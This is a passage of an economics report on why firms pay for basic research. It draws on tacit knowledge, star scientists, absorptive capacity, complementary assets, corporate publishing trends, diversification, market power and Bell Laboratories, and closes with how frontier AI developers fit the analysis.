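The TEA laser partly supports them. Once people knew that a rough electrode would work, they could say so in a sentence. By the time Collins wrote, a journal had published unusually full instructions, down to the manufacturers' part numbers, and two or three companies were selling the laser ready-made. An American laboratory following the instructions still began by telephoning the people who wrote them, though. And nobody could have written down the point about the capacitor lead before knowing that it mattered. In a new field, several years can pass before such knowledge is written down, and during that time others can't copy it.

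If knowledge stays tacit partly by choice, a firm that pays for research can leave know-how in its employees' heads to make it harder to copy. Writing know-how down also has spillovers. Suppose a manual would cost a laboratory $200,000 to write and would save each of ten other laboratories $50,000. Society would gain a net $300,000, but the laboratory that wrote the manual would lose $200,000. Nelson and Arrow's argument therefore applies to explaining a discovery as well as to making one. The calculation is different for software, because a team that releases its code also releases many of the small choices that a paper leaves out.

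### Star scientists in biotechnology

Biotechnology offers evidence of how long scarce skill can keep a discovery exclusive. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues published a method for splicing genes, but at first few people could do it well. The economists Lynne Zucker and Michael Darby call this natural excludability, because the difficulty of the work keeps others out without legal protection. They identified "star" scientists by the number of genetic sequences each had discovered or the number of articles each had published reporting them.

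In *Star Scientists and Institutional Transformation* (1996), Zucker and Darby judged that star scientists' knowledge was extraordinarily valuable for some 10 to 15 years after 1973. Firms tended to start using biotechnology in the places where stars were publishing, and at about the same time. For an average firm, five articles that an academic star wrote with the firm's scientists were associated with about five more products in development, 3.5 more on the market and 860 more employees. Stars may have preferred to work with firms that were already promising, so the collaborations probably didn't cause all of the difference.

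Zucker, Darby and Jeff Armstrong then studied biotechnology firms in California. Firms did much better if a university star had published with their scientists. Other stars at nearby universities made almost no difference. So some of what looks like a spillover from a university to its neighbours may be firms paying scientists for help.

This is good evidence that discoveries can be excludable for a time. It is weaker evidence that firms will pay for basic research, because much of the benefit goes to the person with the skill, who may not work for whoever paid. Universities did much of the original research in biotechnology with public money. An employee who learned a rare skill at a firm's expense can also ask for a raise or leave, as AI researchers often do.

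### Kealey's case for markets

Terence Kealey, whose opposition to public funding came up earlier, has built tacit knowledge into an argument that markets can support science. Kealey and Ricketts (2020), in *Innovative Economic Growth*, call research a "contribution good". Klein (2015), in *Kealey and Ricketts on Science as a Contribution Good*, compares this to a club. Members can all use the club at once, and outsiders can't get in, but the price of entry is the work of mastering the science. Kealey and Ricketts argue that only people who do research can judge and use what other researchers find. (Economists call a firm's ability to use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity.)

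This changes a firm's incentives. Suppose a firm and its rival can each do a project that costs $6 million and is worth $4 million to each of them. The firm's net gain is then:

| What the firm does | Rival does its project | Rival does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Does its own project | $2 million | −$2 million |
| Does nothing, and anyone can copy | $4 million | $0 |
| Does nothing, and only researchers can copy | $0 | $0 |

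If anyone can copy the results, a firm does better by doing no research, as with Bob and Sally's radio station. But if only firms that do research can copy, a firm does better by doing research when its rival does, so two firms already doing research would have no reason to stop.

However, if neither of two firms were doing research, neither would have a reason to start. Kealey and Ricketts acknowledge that researchers in their model worry about having too few fellow contributors to make a field worthwhile. So even if they are right, markets may be better at keeping established fields going than at starting new ones.

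Kealey and Ricketts say that Britain during the Industrial Revolution and the United States in the nineteenth century left civil research to the market and private societies, and that both became technological leaders. France and the German states funded research systematically but had lower incomes per person in 1914 and 1939. Kealey and Ricketts also cite evidence that competitors share knowledge. In a survey of 102 firms, 23 percent of important innovations came from swapping information with rivals, and in another study, 10 of 11 American steel companies regularly exchanged proprietary information.

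The comparison between countries is weak evidence, because Britain and the United States differed from France and Germany in many ways, including natural resources and the size of their markets. The American government also supported some research. In 1887 Congress began to fund the agricultural experiment stations that later worked out how to breed hybrid corn. Germany's record also looks better in some industries. The English chemist William Perkin discovered the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but by 1914 German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and they hired many of their chemists from state-funded universities.

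The evidence on sharing is stronger, though much of it concerns practical knowledge such as the design of steel plants. A firm that gives away a furnace design can expect a useful tip in return fairly soon, which is less likely with a basic finding. Evidence that firms share knowledge also doesn't establish how much research they do. Economists agree that firms would do some basic research without public support, but as the National Research Council points out, that leaves open the question "Will there be enough?"

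Collins's study of laser builders partly supports Kealey and Ricketts's contribution-good model. Nearly every laboratory said it preferred to give information to people who had something to offer in return, as the model predicts. But the British universities rarely shared information with each other, even though they could have learned a lot by doing so. One could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on its electrodes by talking to another. Smaller laboratories were afraid that larger ones would take their ideas and move faster. Most of the know-how in Britain came from a government defence laboratory, which was far enough ahead that it had little to fear from the universities. Most of these laboratories were not firms, but it is hard to see why firms with products to sell would have been more open.

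Kealey and Ricketts (2020) say that their model does not prove that markets will produce the best amount of growth. They also accept that governments may need to fund some research, such as work on rare diseases or the effects of tobacco.

### What costly copying does to the shortfall

If scientific knowledge is hard to copy, a firm keeps more of the value of its research. With the square-root curve from the previous section, a firm that captures 70 percent of the value instead of 40 percent spends 49 percent of the best amount instead of 16 percent. But that calculation assumes the total value stays the same. The total falls when copying is hard, because some people who could have used the knowledge never learn how.

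Suppose a firm can make a discovery for $10 million. If it is the only user, it earns $12 million and its customers gain $4 million. If a rival uses the discovery too, competition lowers the price, so each firm earns $5 million and customers gain $20 million. (Assume that none of the first firm's earnings come at the rival's expense.)

| | Copying costs the rival $1 million | Copying costs the rival $6 million |
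|---|---|---|
| Would the rival copy? | Yes | No |
| Net gain to the firm if it does the research | −$5 million | $2 million |
| Does the firm do the research? | No | Yes |
| Net gain to everyone | $0 | $6 million |
| Best possible net gain to everyone | $19 million | $14 million |

In this example, Kealey is right that costly copying leads a firm to fund research it would otherwise turn down. But everyone would be even better off if the rival spent the $6 million to learn to use the discovery. It doesn't, because it would earn only $5 million and most of the benefit would go to customers.

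A government could pay for courses that cut the cost of copying to $1 million. But then the firm would have no reason to make the discovery, so the government would have to pay for the research too. This is Arrow's conflict between rewarding research and using its results, although here the difficulty of learning limits use, instead of a royalty.

Firms can also waste money when they can keep what they find. Suppose it costs $10 million to look for a discovery, and the first firm to find it would earn $40 million. Three firms might each look for it, since a one-in-three chance of earning $40 million is worth about $13 million on average. Society then spends $30 million on one discovery. The National Research Council accepts that races like this can lead firms to spend too much on some kinds of research, but still thinks underinvestment is more likely overall.

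The difficulty of copying also protects some kinds of knowledge much better than others. Laboratories needed visits and phone calls to learn how to build a TEA laser, but they could learn from a few lines in *New Scientist* that somebody had built one. This news was valuable because the inventors had succeeded despite assurances that the principle could not work. Pasteur's idea about weakened germs would also fit in a sentence, although making a safe vaccine took a great deal of skill. Nelson worried most about general ideas like Pasteur's, and the need for tacit knowledge does least to keep those from spreading.

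## Why some companies pay for science anyway

In 2017 American businesses paid for about $85 billion of basic and applied research, which was 22 percent of their R&D spending and 43 percent of all research in the United States (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020, *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*). Much of it was not basic research, but Du Pont, IBM, AT&T and others have run laboratories that made major scientific discoveries. Firms pay for science partly because the results can be hard to copy, but they can also gain from it even when others can use the results.

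### Rosenberg's reasons

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg addressed this question in a 1990 article, "Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?". He regarded basic research as a very long-term investment, suited to firms that can plan far ahead, and described several ways it can be profitable.

One reason is first-mover advantage. Rivals need time to notice that a discovery matters, and more time to copy it. Suppose a firm spends $10 million on a discovery that earns $6 million a year until rivals catch up. The firm loses $4 million if they catch up after one year and makes $2 million if they take two. But the lead is worth less the longer the firm has to wait for it, and the wait for nylon was about twelve years from the start of basic research to mass production.

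Firms also do basic research without planning to. AcaWiki's summary of *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* describes firms that set out to do applied work and stumbled on basic findings, some of which won Nobel Prizes. Something similar happened at Bell Laboratories around 1930, when AT&T wanted to know what caused the static that could disturb transatlantic radio telephone calls. Karl Jansky, the engineer who investigated, found that some of it came from the Milky Way. His discovery started radio astronomy, which was of no use to a telephone company. Accidents like this explain why some basic findings come from firms, but they don't give a firm a reason to spend more.

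Rosenberg's third reason is that basic research keeps a firm in touch with other researchers. He called it a "ticket of admission" to an information network. A company that wants to use university science needs employees who can understand it, and the best way for them to keep up is to do research themselves. The National Research Council adds that such employees can help a firm figure out how its rivals' technology works.

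Finally, research can be a signal to buyers. In some markets the government is the only customer. An army that wants a new kind of missile can't easily tell which company can build it, and a good record in basic science is evidence of competence.

### Research as a way of learning

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, built a model around the idea that firms do R&D partly to learn from rivals, universities and government laboratories. In the model, the knowledge that a firm can use is:

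z = M + γ(θS + T)

Here M is the firm's own research, S is all the research its rivals do, and θ is the fraction of rivals' research that leaks out. T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university science. The firm's absorptive capacity, γ, is measured as the fraction of this outside knowledge that it can use.

Cohen and Levinthal assumed that γ rises with M, so a firm that does more research can also use more of everyone else's. If γ were fixed, a firm could use the same share of outside knowledge without doing any research. An extra dollar of research raises z by 1 + γ′(θS + T), where γ′ is the amount by which that dollar raises γ. The 1 is the dollar's addition to the firm's own knowledge, and the second term is the extra outside knowledge the firm can now use. The second term is larger when there is more outside knowledge.

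Suppose, for example, that rivals spend $100 million on research, T is worth $40 million, and γ = M/(M + 10), with amounts in millions. Suppose also that each $1 million of usable knowledge earns the firm $500,000. The firm's own research would then lose money if it did not help the firm learn.

| Amounts in $ millions | Nothing leaks from rivals (θ = 0) | Half leaks from rivals (θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
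| Outside knowledge available | 40 | 90 |
| Most profitable research spending | 10 | 20 |
| Fraction of outside knowledge the firm can use | 50% | 67% |
| Usable knowledge | 30 | 80 |
| Profit after paying for research | 5 | 20 |

The leak doubles the firm's research spending. If γ didn't depend on M, the firm would spend nothing in either case.

But the table leaves out the research that leaks from the firm to its rivals. If half of their research reaches the firm, half of its research probably reaches them, and they may use it to take its customers. In this example, if each dollar of research cost the firm 62.5 cents in lost business, it would go back to spending $10 million. If it lost more than that, spillovers would reduce its research, as Nelson and Arrow expected. So Cohen and Levinthal claimed only that spillovers within an industry *may* encourage research. In their regressions,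 the ease of learning affected how R&D spending responded to appropriability, the degree to which firms can capture the returns from their own research.

The model is about R&D in general. Leahy and Neary (2007) limited their later version to small improvements in production processes, because these seemed to fit the industries where absorptive capacity had been found to matter, from cars to pharmaceuticals. So the model shows how learning could make basic research worthwhile, but evidence from cost-cutting in factories can't establish that it does.

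### Owning what an idea needs

In 1986 the economist David Teece argued that when an idea is easy to copy, the profits often go to whoever owns the other things needed to sell it, such as factories, a trusted brand or a sales network. He called these complementary assets. A rival that has copied the idea still has to build or rent them.

Teece's best-known example is the CT scanner. The British company EMI introduced it in the early 1970s, and its inventor, Godfrey Hounsfield, later shared a Nobel Prize. Hospitals needed training, maintenance and quick repairs, and EMI had little experience providing them. General Electric already sold medical equipment to American hospitals and had the staff to service it. EMI lost its lead and was out of the business within about a decade.

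In the 1970s, Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center developed an early computer with windows and icons, but Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from that idea. The centre also developed the laser printer, which was close to Xerox's main business of copiers. Arora and colleagues note that inventions like this let Xerox recover its spending on the centre, at least for a time.

Complementary assets therefore give a firm a reason to do research near its existing products. They give it much less reason to pursue general findings, because no firm owns the factories and sales networks for every use. The poultry company in the Pasteur example would have had no way to sell vaccines to doctors.

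The assets are also profitable when someone else does the research. General Electric, for example, profited from a machine that EMI invented. A firm with a strong sales network may reasonably wait for other people's discoveries, unless it needs its own research to recognise them or move quickly.

### Scientists who accept lower pay

A firm that lets its scientists publish may also be able to pay them less. Scientists tend to want recognition from their colleagues and a say in what they study. If these matter enough to them, they will accept a lower salary.

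It is hard to tell whether scientists accept lower pay for more freedom by comparing the salaries of different people, because the best scientists can get jobs that offer both more money and more freedom. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, instead compared different offers made to the same person. In 1998 and 1999 he surveyed biologists with PhDs who were looking for permanent research jobs, most of them finishing temporary university posts. He found them through four research institutions, two job fairs and a résumé website for biologists. After he dropped non-research jobs and people with only one offer, he had 66 biologists with 166 offers, 123 of which had usable salary data. The average salary was a little over $60,000.

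Stern found that when the same biologist received several job offers, those that allowed publishing paid roughly 25 percent less. When he ignored who had received each offer, the ones that allowed publishing paid about 3 percent more, a difference that could easily be chance. Offers that let the biologists continue their existing projects also paid less, partly because of differences between types of employer, such as universities and companies.

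The main estimate is fragile. More than 90 percent of the offers allowed publishing, so the comparison rests on at most about a dozen that did not. The discount was smaller and only marginally significant when Stern left out university jobs, and the sample was too small to draw many conclusions about other sciences. But he got a similar result with another measure. Among non-university offers, those with the strongest incentives to publish paid about 20 percent less than those with the weakest.

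Stern calculated that if salaries are two-thirds of a firm's research costs, a 20 percent discount on them lets it hire nearly 15 percent more scientists for the same money. Earlier work had found that drug companies with strong ties to science were about 40 percent more productive in research. Stern thought that cheaper staff could account for around two-fifths of that advantage, and that hiring better scientists might account for some of the rest. So firms may gain less from Rosenberg's ticket of admission to science than the 40 percent suggests.

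A discount of this size doesn't make every worthwhile project profitable for the firm. Project C in the first table of this report costs $10 million and earns the firm $6 million. A 25 percent cut in salaries would reduce the cost to about $8.3 million, and the firm would still turn the project down. But unlike most of the others, this motive gives firms a reason to share what they find.

### Large firms' retreat from publishing

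If these motives were strong and stable, companies would presumably have kept up their science. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) studied more than 4,000 listed American companies from 1980 to 2006 and counted 452,297 scientific articles with at least one author employed by these companies. Among firms that published, the average number of articles a year fell by about 60 percent, while the average number of patents roughly doubled.

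Part of the fall came from new companies that published little. But firms already publishing in the early 1980s also cut back, from about 19 articles a year to about 14 ten years later. IBM published 594 articles in 1981, 1,212 in 1992 and 602 in 2006. Most of the decline was in influential journals and highly cited articles. Drug and energy companies published more articles overall, but fewer in the most influential journals.

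The obvious explanations are that research had become more expensive, that it had become less useful to the firms that paid for it, or that firms were still doing it but had stopped publishing.

The researchers used share prices to distinguish between the first two explanations. A firm's past research should gain value if new research has become more expensive, since the past work would cost more to replace, and lose value if research has become less useful to the firm. For firms with established research programmes, each extra article was associated with about $900,000 of stock market value in the 1980s and about $295,000 by the end of the 1990s. The value associated with patents did not fall in this way. This suggests that research had become less useful to the firms that paid for it.

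To check the third explanation, the researchers looked at 26,884 takeovers. A buyer that still valued scientific ability should pay for it even if it planned to keep the results secret. In the earlier years, buyers paid more for companies that had published more, but in the later years the difference was close to zero. Scientists whose companies were taken over between 1997 and 2004 also published about a third less afterwards. The researchers concede they can't rule out a change in publishing habits, but official statistics also show that research fell from 28 percent of corporate R&D in 1985 to 21 percent in 2009.

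Science does not seem to have become less useful to inventors. The share of American patents citing scientific articles rose from about 10.6 percent in 1998 to 12 percent in 2008, and the articles that companies' patents cited were no older than before. Citations to science became more common in the patents of firms that published research, but not in those of firms that didn't. Cohen and Levinthal's model would predict this difference, though companies with more use for science may simply be more likely to publish.

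So the private value of corporate science seems to have fallen while its value to others held up, which would worsen underinvestment. Arora and colleagues list possible causes, including stronger competition and impatient shareholders, without choosing between them. They also note that inventions became easier to buy. In a survey covering 2007 to 2009, 49 percent of innovating firms said their most important new product had come from an outside source.

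The history of corporate laboratories fits this last cause. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, argues that American companies took up basic research between the world wars because science was opening up opportunities and universities were still underdeveloped. As universities and start-ups improved, companies had less need to do the research themselves.

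### When rivals use the results

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer measured how the amount of research a company does depends on who uses that research. They studied 3,807 listed American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015, which published about 800,000 articles. They counted a citation to a company's article in its own patents as internal use and a citation in another company's patents as a spillover, which they weighted more heavily the more closely the two companies competed.

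Patent citations are an imperfect record of which companies used which science, so the researchers checked them against a 1994 survey in which research managers rated how useful other firms' findings were. Companies that gave high ratings also had patents that cited more corporate science.

The results went in the expected directions:

- Doubling the citations from a company's own patents went with about 5 percent more articles two years later.
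- Doubling the citations from rivals' patents went with about 5 percent fewer.

The second figure may be too small. When a field becomes promising, a company does more research in it and its rivals cite more of that research, which hides some of the harm from those citations. The researchers therefore looked at changes in rivals' patenting caused by R&D tax credits, which are unlikely to depend on how promising a field is. With this method, doubling rivals' citations was associated with about 10 percent fewer articles. One extra citation from a rival offset the benefit of about 0.6 extra internal citations. The researchers do not claim that even these estimates show cause and effect.

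This goes beyond Nelson and Arrow's main argument, in which a firm ignores benefits to others, because here a rival's benefit is also the firm's loss. Project B in the first table costs $10 million, earns the firm $15 million and is worth $30 million in total. If a rival could use the results to take $6 million of the firm's business, the firm would earn only $9 million from the project, less than it cost, and would turn it down even though the total value was still $30 million.

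Some spillovers don't do this damage. Companies whose articles were cited received an average of 8.6 citations a year from other companies' patents and 3.9 from their own. Weighting the outside citations by how closely the companies competed reduced their average to 3.1, so much of the benefit to outsiders went to companies that were not close competitors.

A company can't easily choose research projects that are useful only to itself, because the research it uses most tends to be the research others use too. Articles that a company's own patents cited received an average of 1.1 citations from outside, compared with 0.1 for its other articles.

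Some results in the same study support Cohen and Levinthal. Companies published more when their rivals had published more, and the link was stronger for firms working on similar technology. The chance to learn from others seems to encourage research, even though leaks to rivals discourage it. Companies could also have published more when others had because promising fields attract everyone at once.

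Most firms probably don't do research mainly to impress customers or recruits. If they did, citations from other companies would confirm the research's quality and should raise the firm's market value, but the study also found that more citations from rivals went with lower market value. This signalling motive could still matter where the government is the only buyer.

Rivals' use of corporate research has grown relative to companies' use of their own. The American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021) reports that rivals cited a company's research about as often as the company itself did in 1990, and twice as often by 2015. Arora and colleagues suggest this as one reason research has become a smaller part of corporate R&D.

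### Which motives close the gap

None of these motives makes a firm count the benefits to others, so none can be relied on to raise spending to the best amount for society. Some still narrow the gap, while others raise spending without narrowing it.

In the square-root example from the section on Nelson and Arrow, the firm captures 40 percent of the value of its research and spends $16 million, when the best amount for society is $100 million. If each dollar of research also brought the firm a side benefit of 20 cents, its most profitable spending would rise to $25 million. Whether the extra spending helps depends on where the 20 cents come from.

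| Amounts in $ millions | No side benefit | Side benefit is a gain to society too | Side benefit comes at a rival's expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's spending | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| Best amount for society | 100 | 156 | 100 |
| Firm's spending as a share of the best amount | 16% | 16% | 25% |

If the side benefit is a real gain, it makes research more valuable to society, so the best amount of research rises too. The firm spends more, but still only 16 percent of what it should. Learning from other people's science is mostly a real gain, because it uses knowledge that would otherwise go to waste. So is the pay that scientists give up, because they get something they value more in return.

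If the side benefit comes from a rival, as when two companies do research to impress the same government buyer, the firm's spending gets closer to the best amount, but only by accident. With a side benefit of 60 cents on the dollar, the firm would spend exactly the best amount, $100 million, and with a larger one it would spend too much. A first-mover advantage can have the same effect when firms race for a profit that only one of them can get.

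Complementary assets, such as a good sales network, increase the share of the value that the firm captures. If they raised that share from 40 to 60 percent, the firm would spend 36 percent of the best amount instead of 16 percent. This is the most direct way to narrow the gap, but it works mainly for findings close to what the firm already sells. Use by rivals lowers the firm's share. If the share fell from 40 to 30 percent, spending would fall to 9 percent of the best amount.

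## Whether large, diversified or dominant firms do more basic research

Du Pont and AT&T were large, diversified and dominant in at least one market. These traits often go together, but they affect research differently. A large firm has more sales from which to recover the cost of a finding. A diversified firm can use more kinds of findings. A dominant firm has less to fear from copying, but may gain less from improving what it already sells.

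### Size

In the 1990s the economists Wesley Cohen and Steven Klepper argued that size should matter because a large firm can spread the cost of a finding over more units. Suppose a finding costs $5 million and cuts the cost of making a product by $1 a unit. The research is worth doing for a firm that sells 10 million units, which would save $10 million, but not for one that sells 2 million units and would save only $2 million.

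This could also explain why large firms tend to get fewer inventions per dollar of R&D, which looks like waste. If a second finding costs $5 million and saves only 60 cents a unit, the large firm still saves $6 million in total and goes ahead. Its average return falls because it takes on weaker projects that small firms would drop, and many of those are worth doing.

Large firms' advantage would disappear if small firms could easily sell their findings to large ones or grow quickly enough to use them fully. Cohen and Klepper thought the advantage came partly from the difficulty of selling information, which Arrow had argued is hard to sell because buyers can't value it in advance.

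Spreading research costs over more sales helps less with basic research, because the results may not apply to anything the firm sells. A poultry company ten times as large could have earned ten times as much from Pasteur's chicken vaccine, but it would still have had no use for his human vaccines.

### Diversification

Nelson thought that the range of a firm's activities mattered more than its size, because a firm active in many fields is more likely to have a use for an unexpected result. Carothers had no particular product in mind when he began the work that led to nylon, but Du Pont believed that any breakthrough in a new field of chemistry would probably be valuable to the company.

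Suppose a $10 million project has one chance in ten of being useful in each of ten industries, and each use would be worth $20 million to a firm already established there. A firm in one of these industries can expect to earn $2 million from the project. A firm in six of them can expect $12 million, so only the second firm can expect to earn more than the project costs.

*Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) tested this with a French government survey that asked firms how they divided their research between basic and applied work. The data contain 13,708 observations from 2000 to 2006, each for one firm in one year, and cover firms with more than 20 employees that did some R&D. On average the firms operated in about two of ten broad industries, and 27 percent did some basic research.

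Firms that operated in more industries spent more on basic research relative to applied research. Each additional industry raised the ratio by about three percentage points, which is half the average ratio for a firm in a single industry. This estimate controls for the number of employees, which made very little difference to the ratio among firms in the same number of industries. Large firms may still do more basic research in total, since the ratio doesn't measure how much a firm spends overall.

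The link could also run the other way, if firms that are good at basic research expand into new industries to use it. To check this, the researchers used the nationalisations that began in France after 1981. François Mitterrand's government took over many companies and often merged unrelated ones into conglomerates, most of which later governments privatised. Firms that had been partly or wholly state-owned in the mid-1980s were still in more industries twenty years later. When the researchers used only the differences in diversification associated with this past state ownership, the estimated effect of diversification on basic research was more than twice as large. This is fairly good evidence, though former state companies may also have inherited laboratories or a habit of doing science. The researchers controlled for current state ownership, public subsidies and links with universities.

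### What this implies for research subsidies

Akcigit and colleagues then built a model of the economy to work out how much the missing basic research costs. In the model, a basic discovery improves one of the firm's products and sometimes has further uses, mostly in other industries. The firm can exploit those uses only in industries where it already operates. The expected number of further uses it can exploit is:

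p × m/M

Here p is the average number of further uses per discovery, m is the number of industries the firm is in, and M is the number of industries in the economy. They estimated p at about 0.12, so 100 basic discoveries have about 12 further uses. In an economy with ten industries, a firm in two of them can exploit about two of those uses, and a firm in eight can exploit about nine.

Basic discoveries also help whoever works on the same product next. For about eight and a half years after a basic discovery, an applied invention improves the product by 7.9 percent on average instead of 5 percent. These estimates come from patent citations, with patents from public institutions as a rough stand-in for basic research, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

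In this model, firms do too little basic research and too much applied research. The excess of applied research arises partly because a firm that improves a rival's product by 5 percent takes over all of that product's sales, so most of its gain is the rival's loss.

The table compares French policy, which already subsidised about 10 percent of firms' R&D, with two other policies and with the best outcome the model allows. It shows the gains as the equivalent rise in people's consumption.

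| | Workers in applied research | Workers in basic research | Growth per year | Gain over current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 13.3% | 1.1% | 1.35% | – |
| Best single subsidy for all research (30%) | 16.0% | 2.0% | 1.68% | 0.6% |
| Best separate subsidies (49% basic, 11% applied) | 10.8% | 5.6% | 1.71% | 2.8% |
| Best possible | 10.2% | 6.7% | 1.88% | 4.6% |

Research employs 14.4 percent of workers, not far below the best level of 16.9 percent. The larger problem is that too many of them do applied rather than basic research. A uniform subsidy, such as an ordinary R&D tax credit, draws even more people into applied research, so it achieves only about 13 percent of the possible gain. Separate subsidies for basic and applied research achieve about 61 percent.

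Firms would have a reason to call their applied research basic. Akcigit and colleagues calculated that separate subsidies keep most of their advantage as long as firms mislabel less than about half of their applied spending. They also cite a study of a Chinese tax break for R&D, which found that about 30 percent of the reported increase in R&D spending was relabelled administrative spending.

In a version of the model in which some firms can never do basic research, whatever industries they are in, the best uniform subsidy gained almost nothing. Separate subsidies gained about 1.5 percent out of a possible 2 percent. Separate subsidies still did better, though the sizes of the gains depend a lot on the assumptions.

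### Market power and the replacement effect

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms with market power were the main source of technical progress, because they had profits to pay for research and could expect to keep the rewards for a while. Nelson argued similarly that a firm facing strong competition has little patience for basic research results that don't quickly lead to a patent, while a monopolist can hold on to a finding until it becomes useful.

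Arrow argued that a monopolist has less incentive to innovate than a competitive firm, because it already earns profits from its old technology and a new one would partly replace them. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Suppose that at a price of p dollars, customers buy 100 − p units of a product. Each unit costs $60 to make, and an invention would cut the cost to $50.

- In a competitive industry, the price is $60 and customers buy 40 units. An inventor with a patent can charge the firms a royalty of up to $10 a unit, since at a higher royalty they would go back to the old method. The price stays at $60 and the inventor earns $400.
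- A monopolist charges $80 before the invention, sells 20 units and earns $400. After the invention it charges $75, sells 25 units and earns $625. It gains $225.
- Society would gain the most if the price fell to $50. The buyers of the first 40 units would save $10 each, and customers would buy 10 more units worth an average of $5 more than they cost. The total gain is $450.

If the invention costs $300 to develop, the independent inventor will go ahead and the monopolist won't. If it costs $420, neither will, even though it is worth developing.

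The replacement effect is proportionally smaller for larger inventions. If the invention cut the cost to $10, the independent inventor would earn $2,025 and the monopolist would gain $1,625. The $400 difference is the monopolist's entire old profit, so it can't get any larger. But the monopolist's incentive has risen from 56 percent of the inventor's to 80 percent. This case matters more if basic research tends to lead to large inventions.

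The comparison also assumes that the inventor can collect the full royalty. Arrow accepted that a monopolist might be better at capturing the value of an invention, and that this could outweigh the replacement effect. In the first example, an inventor who collected only half the royalties would earn $200, less than the monopolist's $225. Since basic findings are especially hard to charge for, Schumpeter's argument is probably stronger for basic research than for ordinary inventions.

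### The threat of a newcomer

Arrow also assumed that only the monopolist could make the invention. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed that the result can reverse if a newcomer could make it instead.

If the newcomer gets the invention that cuts the cost from $60 to $50, it can charge just under $60, take all the customers and earn about $400, while the monopolist earns nothing. If the monopolist gets it, the monopolist earns $625. So the newcomer would pay at most $400 for the invention, and the monopolist would pay up to $625. The monopolist may even patent an invention it never plans to use.

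This depends on the biggest spender being sure to win. In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum studied races in which nobody knows when the invention will come. While the race goes on, the monopolist keeps earning its old profits, so it has less reason to hurry than a newcomer does. She found that the monopolist invests less than the newcomer when the invention is large enough to make the old technology worthless.

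Gilbert and Newbery's argument applies best to inventions that one firm can own. A patent on a cheaper process keeps a newcomer out, but a general finding usually doesn't, because the newcomer can read about it or discover it independently. A dominant firm that fears newcomers therefore has a stronger reason to race for patents than to do basic research.

Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and their co-authors reported in 2005 that British industries produced the most patents, weighted by citations, at moderate levels of competition, so a graph of patents against competition looks like an upside-down U. Their explanation combines Schumpeter and Arrow. Where rivals are about equally good, stronger competition cuts the profits of firms that don't innovate, so each tries to get ahead. Where one firm is far ahead, stronger competition makes catching up less profitable, so the others may give up.

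The evidence for the inverted U is mixed. Aamir Hashmi later found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data. Patents are a poor measure of basic research, and competition may start to discourage science sooner than it discourages patenting, because firms publish less when their rivals use what they publish, as the previous section described. In the French data, more profitable firms did not put a larger share of their research spending into basic work, which gives Schumpeter little support, though profits are only a rough sign of market power.

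### Bell Laboratories

AT&T's telephone monopoly is the best-known example of protected income paying for science. In 1956 AT&T's group of companies, the Bell System, owned or controlled 98 percent of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of local ones. Its manufacturing company, Western Electric, made over 90 percent of telecommunications equipment and sold it to Bell's telephone companies. Regulators set telephone charges to cover Bell's costs plus a permitted profit, so Bell had little to gain by cutting research.

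In 1950 Bell Laboratories had 6,000 employees, including about 1 percent of all US scientists and engineers. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that when Bell founded the laboratories in 1925, nobody knew which parts of science would help with electric communication. Bell assumed that basic research would eventually be useful somewhere in such a large system. The first head of research listed physiology, psychology and meteorology among the fields his department would cover. The laboratories later produced the transistor, the solar cell and information theory, the mathematics of sending messages.

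Bell could use only part of what it found. A government investigation in 1934 reported that the company owned or controlled 9,255 patents and actively used 4,225 of them.

Bell was large, active in many fields of technology and a monopolist, so we can't tell from its example which of these traits mattered most. A 1956 court settlement offers better evidence about two of them. The US government had sued Bell in 1949 for monopolising telephone equipment, seeking to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell's research, lobbied against the split. The settlement, a consent decree, left Bell intact but required it to license its 7,820 existing patents for free and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

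Watzinger and colleagues compared Bell's patents with other patents from the same year and field that inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited Bell's patents about 17 percent more than they otherwise would have. Citations from young, small companies and individual inventors rose by about 32 percent, and those from everyone else by about 6 percent. Four large companies that already had access to Bell's patents did not start citing them more, which suggests that free licensing caused the increase.

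Bell's royalties had been only 1 to 6 percent of the sales price, so they probably weren't the main obstacle. Bell preferred to trade licences for access to other companies' patents, and a start-up had few to trade. This underuse differs from that in Arrow's royalty example, where the price itself keeps users away.

The increase was all outside telecommunications equipment. Bell's telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so other companies had little reason to invent a better one. The journal version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) also reports a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

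Bell did not cut its research much after losing these patents. It built on its own freed patents slightly less often, but others increased their use of them by more. Its total patenting fell only a little below what Watzinger and colleagues would have expected, and the laboratories grew to 15,000 employees by 1965. Bell still had its telephone income, and it could charge reasonable royalties on new patents.

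The ban on other businesses increased the share of Bell's new patents that concerned telecommunications, the only industry in which it could now sell anything. This is what Nelson's argument predicts, but patents mostly record inventions, so Bell's basic research may have changed less.

### Where frontier developers fit

Google's parent, Alphabet, sells advertising, cloud computing and phone software, and owns the robotaxi company Waymo and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from one product line, access to their language models. Alphabet is much larger than either, but a company's ability to spread research costs depends on how much it sells of the product that a finding improves. All three have enough language-model customers to spread the cost of understanding their models widely.

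Google is more diversified than OpenAI or Anthropic. Self-driving cars, drug-discovery software and chatbots all run on neural networks, so a general finding about such networks might help with any of them. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one product line, but customers use language models for everything from programming to legal work, so an unexpected finding about language models is likely to help with some of those uses. The two companies have less use for findings about other kinds of neural network.

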